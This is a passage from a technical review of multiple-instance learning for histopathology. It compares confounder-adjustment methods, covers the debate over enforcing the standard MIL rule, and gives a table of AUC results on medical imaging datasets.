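All three methods have a more basic weakness, which is that the final layers still receive the original features in full and still train on the same labels. The methods only append a weighted average of the clusters to those features, with weights that depend on the slide or tile. If the original features reveal the stain or the number of tiles, the model can still use that information. In the colour experiment of Liu and colleagues, an attention model designed to correct for confounders failed along with the other attention models.

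The reported gains vary. With one set of tile features, IBMIL raised the AUC of attention pooling on CAMELYON-16 from 0.841 to 0.904. The ICMIL paper, using different features, reports a lower AUC for IBMIL (0.932) than for plain attention pooling (0.962), and 0.972 for ICMIL. With one image encoder, adding CaMIL raised the AUC of all six models by 0.013 to 0.068. With another encoder, the changes ranged from −0.003 to 0.027. These results come from held-out slides from the same collection as the training slides, where a shortcut that survived the adjustment would still work.

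The descriptions of all three methods focus on staining, scanners and tissue preparation, not bag size. The methods might reduce reliance on common background patterns, but there is no particular reason to expect them to keep a model from counting.

### The dispute over enforcing the rule

Raff and Holt consider an unconstrained model invalid wherever the standard rule is known to be true, even if the model has the best test score. They argue that a signal the rule forbids may help in the laboratory and then disappear or reverse once the model is in use. Anyone who knows the rule can exclude such signals in advance.

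Foulds and Frank accept other rules as long as researchers state them. This is compatible with Raff and Holt's position on tasks where the standard rule holds, but Raff and Holt also write that a model that fails their first test "fails all possible MIL models", because every version of MIL requires the presence of something to make a bag positive. That is too strong. Foulds and Frank's desert scene must have sand and no water, and under a count-based rule with an upper limit, one more instance can make a positive bag negative. A model for such tasks must be able to treat an added instance as evidence for a negative label, which the test penalises.

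Dhrubo and colleagues agree with Raff and Holt but acknowledge that unconstrained models may be better in some circumstances. The table gives their AUCs on medical images, including results for DSMIL, an unconstrained model that uses attention.

| Dataset | CausalMIL | VSA-MIL | DSMIL (unconstrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON-16 | 0.740 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Lung cancer type | 0.954 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
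| Mammograms | 0.701 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Brain tumours | 0.722 | 0.870 | 0.984 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| Brain haemorrhage | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.960 |

DSMIL leads on four of the six datasets. Dhrubo and colleagues regard the use of forbidden signals as cheating, but we can't tell from these scores whether DSMIL leads because it uses such signals or because it makes better use of the tissue. For lung cancer type, it isn't clear which signals should be forbidden, because every slide shows one of two cancers and the absence of one is good evidence for the other.

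The standard rule relates the instances' true labels to the bag's label. Even when the rule holds, it does not determine the best prediction from imperfect features. If an encoder cannot recognise a very small metastasis, altered tissue nearby is real evidence of it, and a model that has to ignore this evidence will miss some cancers that a model able to use it would find.

The constraint is worth losing some accuracy for in malware detection, where an attacker can add instances freely, and in any task where the user needs to find the witness. For sorting slides from the same hospitals that supplied the training data, an unconstrained model may be the better choice if it passes the editing tests, especially the removal of the tumour. Constrained models need testing too. On the new hospitals in CAMELYON-17, mi-Net and CausalMIL did much worse than unconstrained attention pooling.
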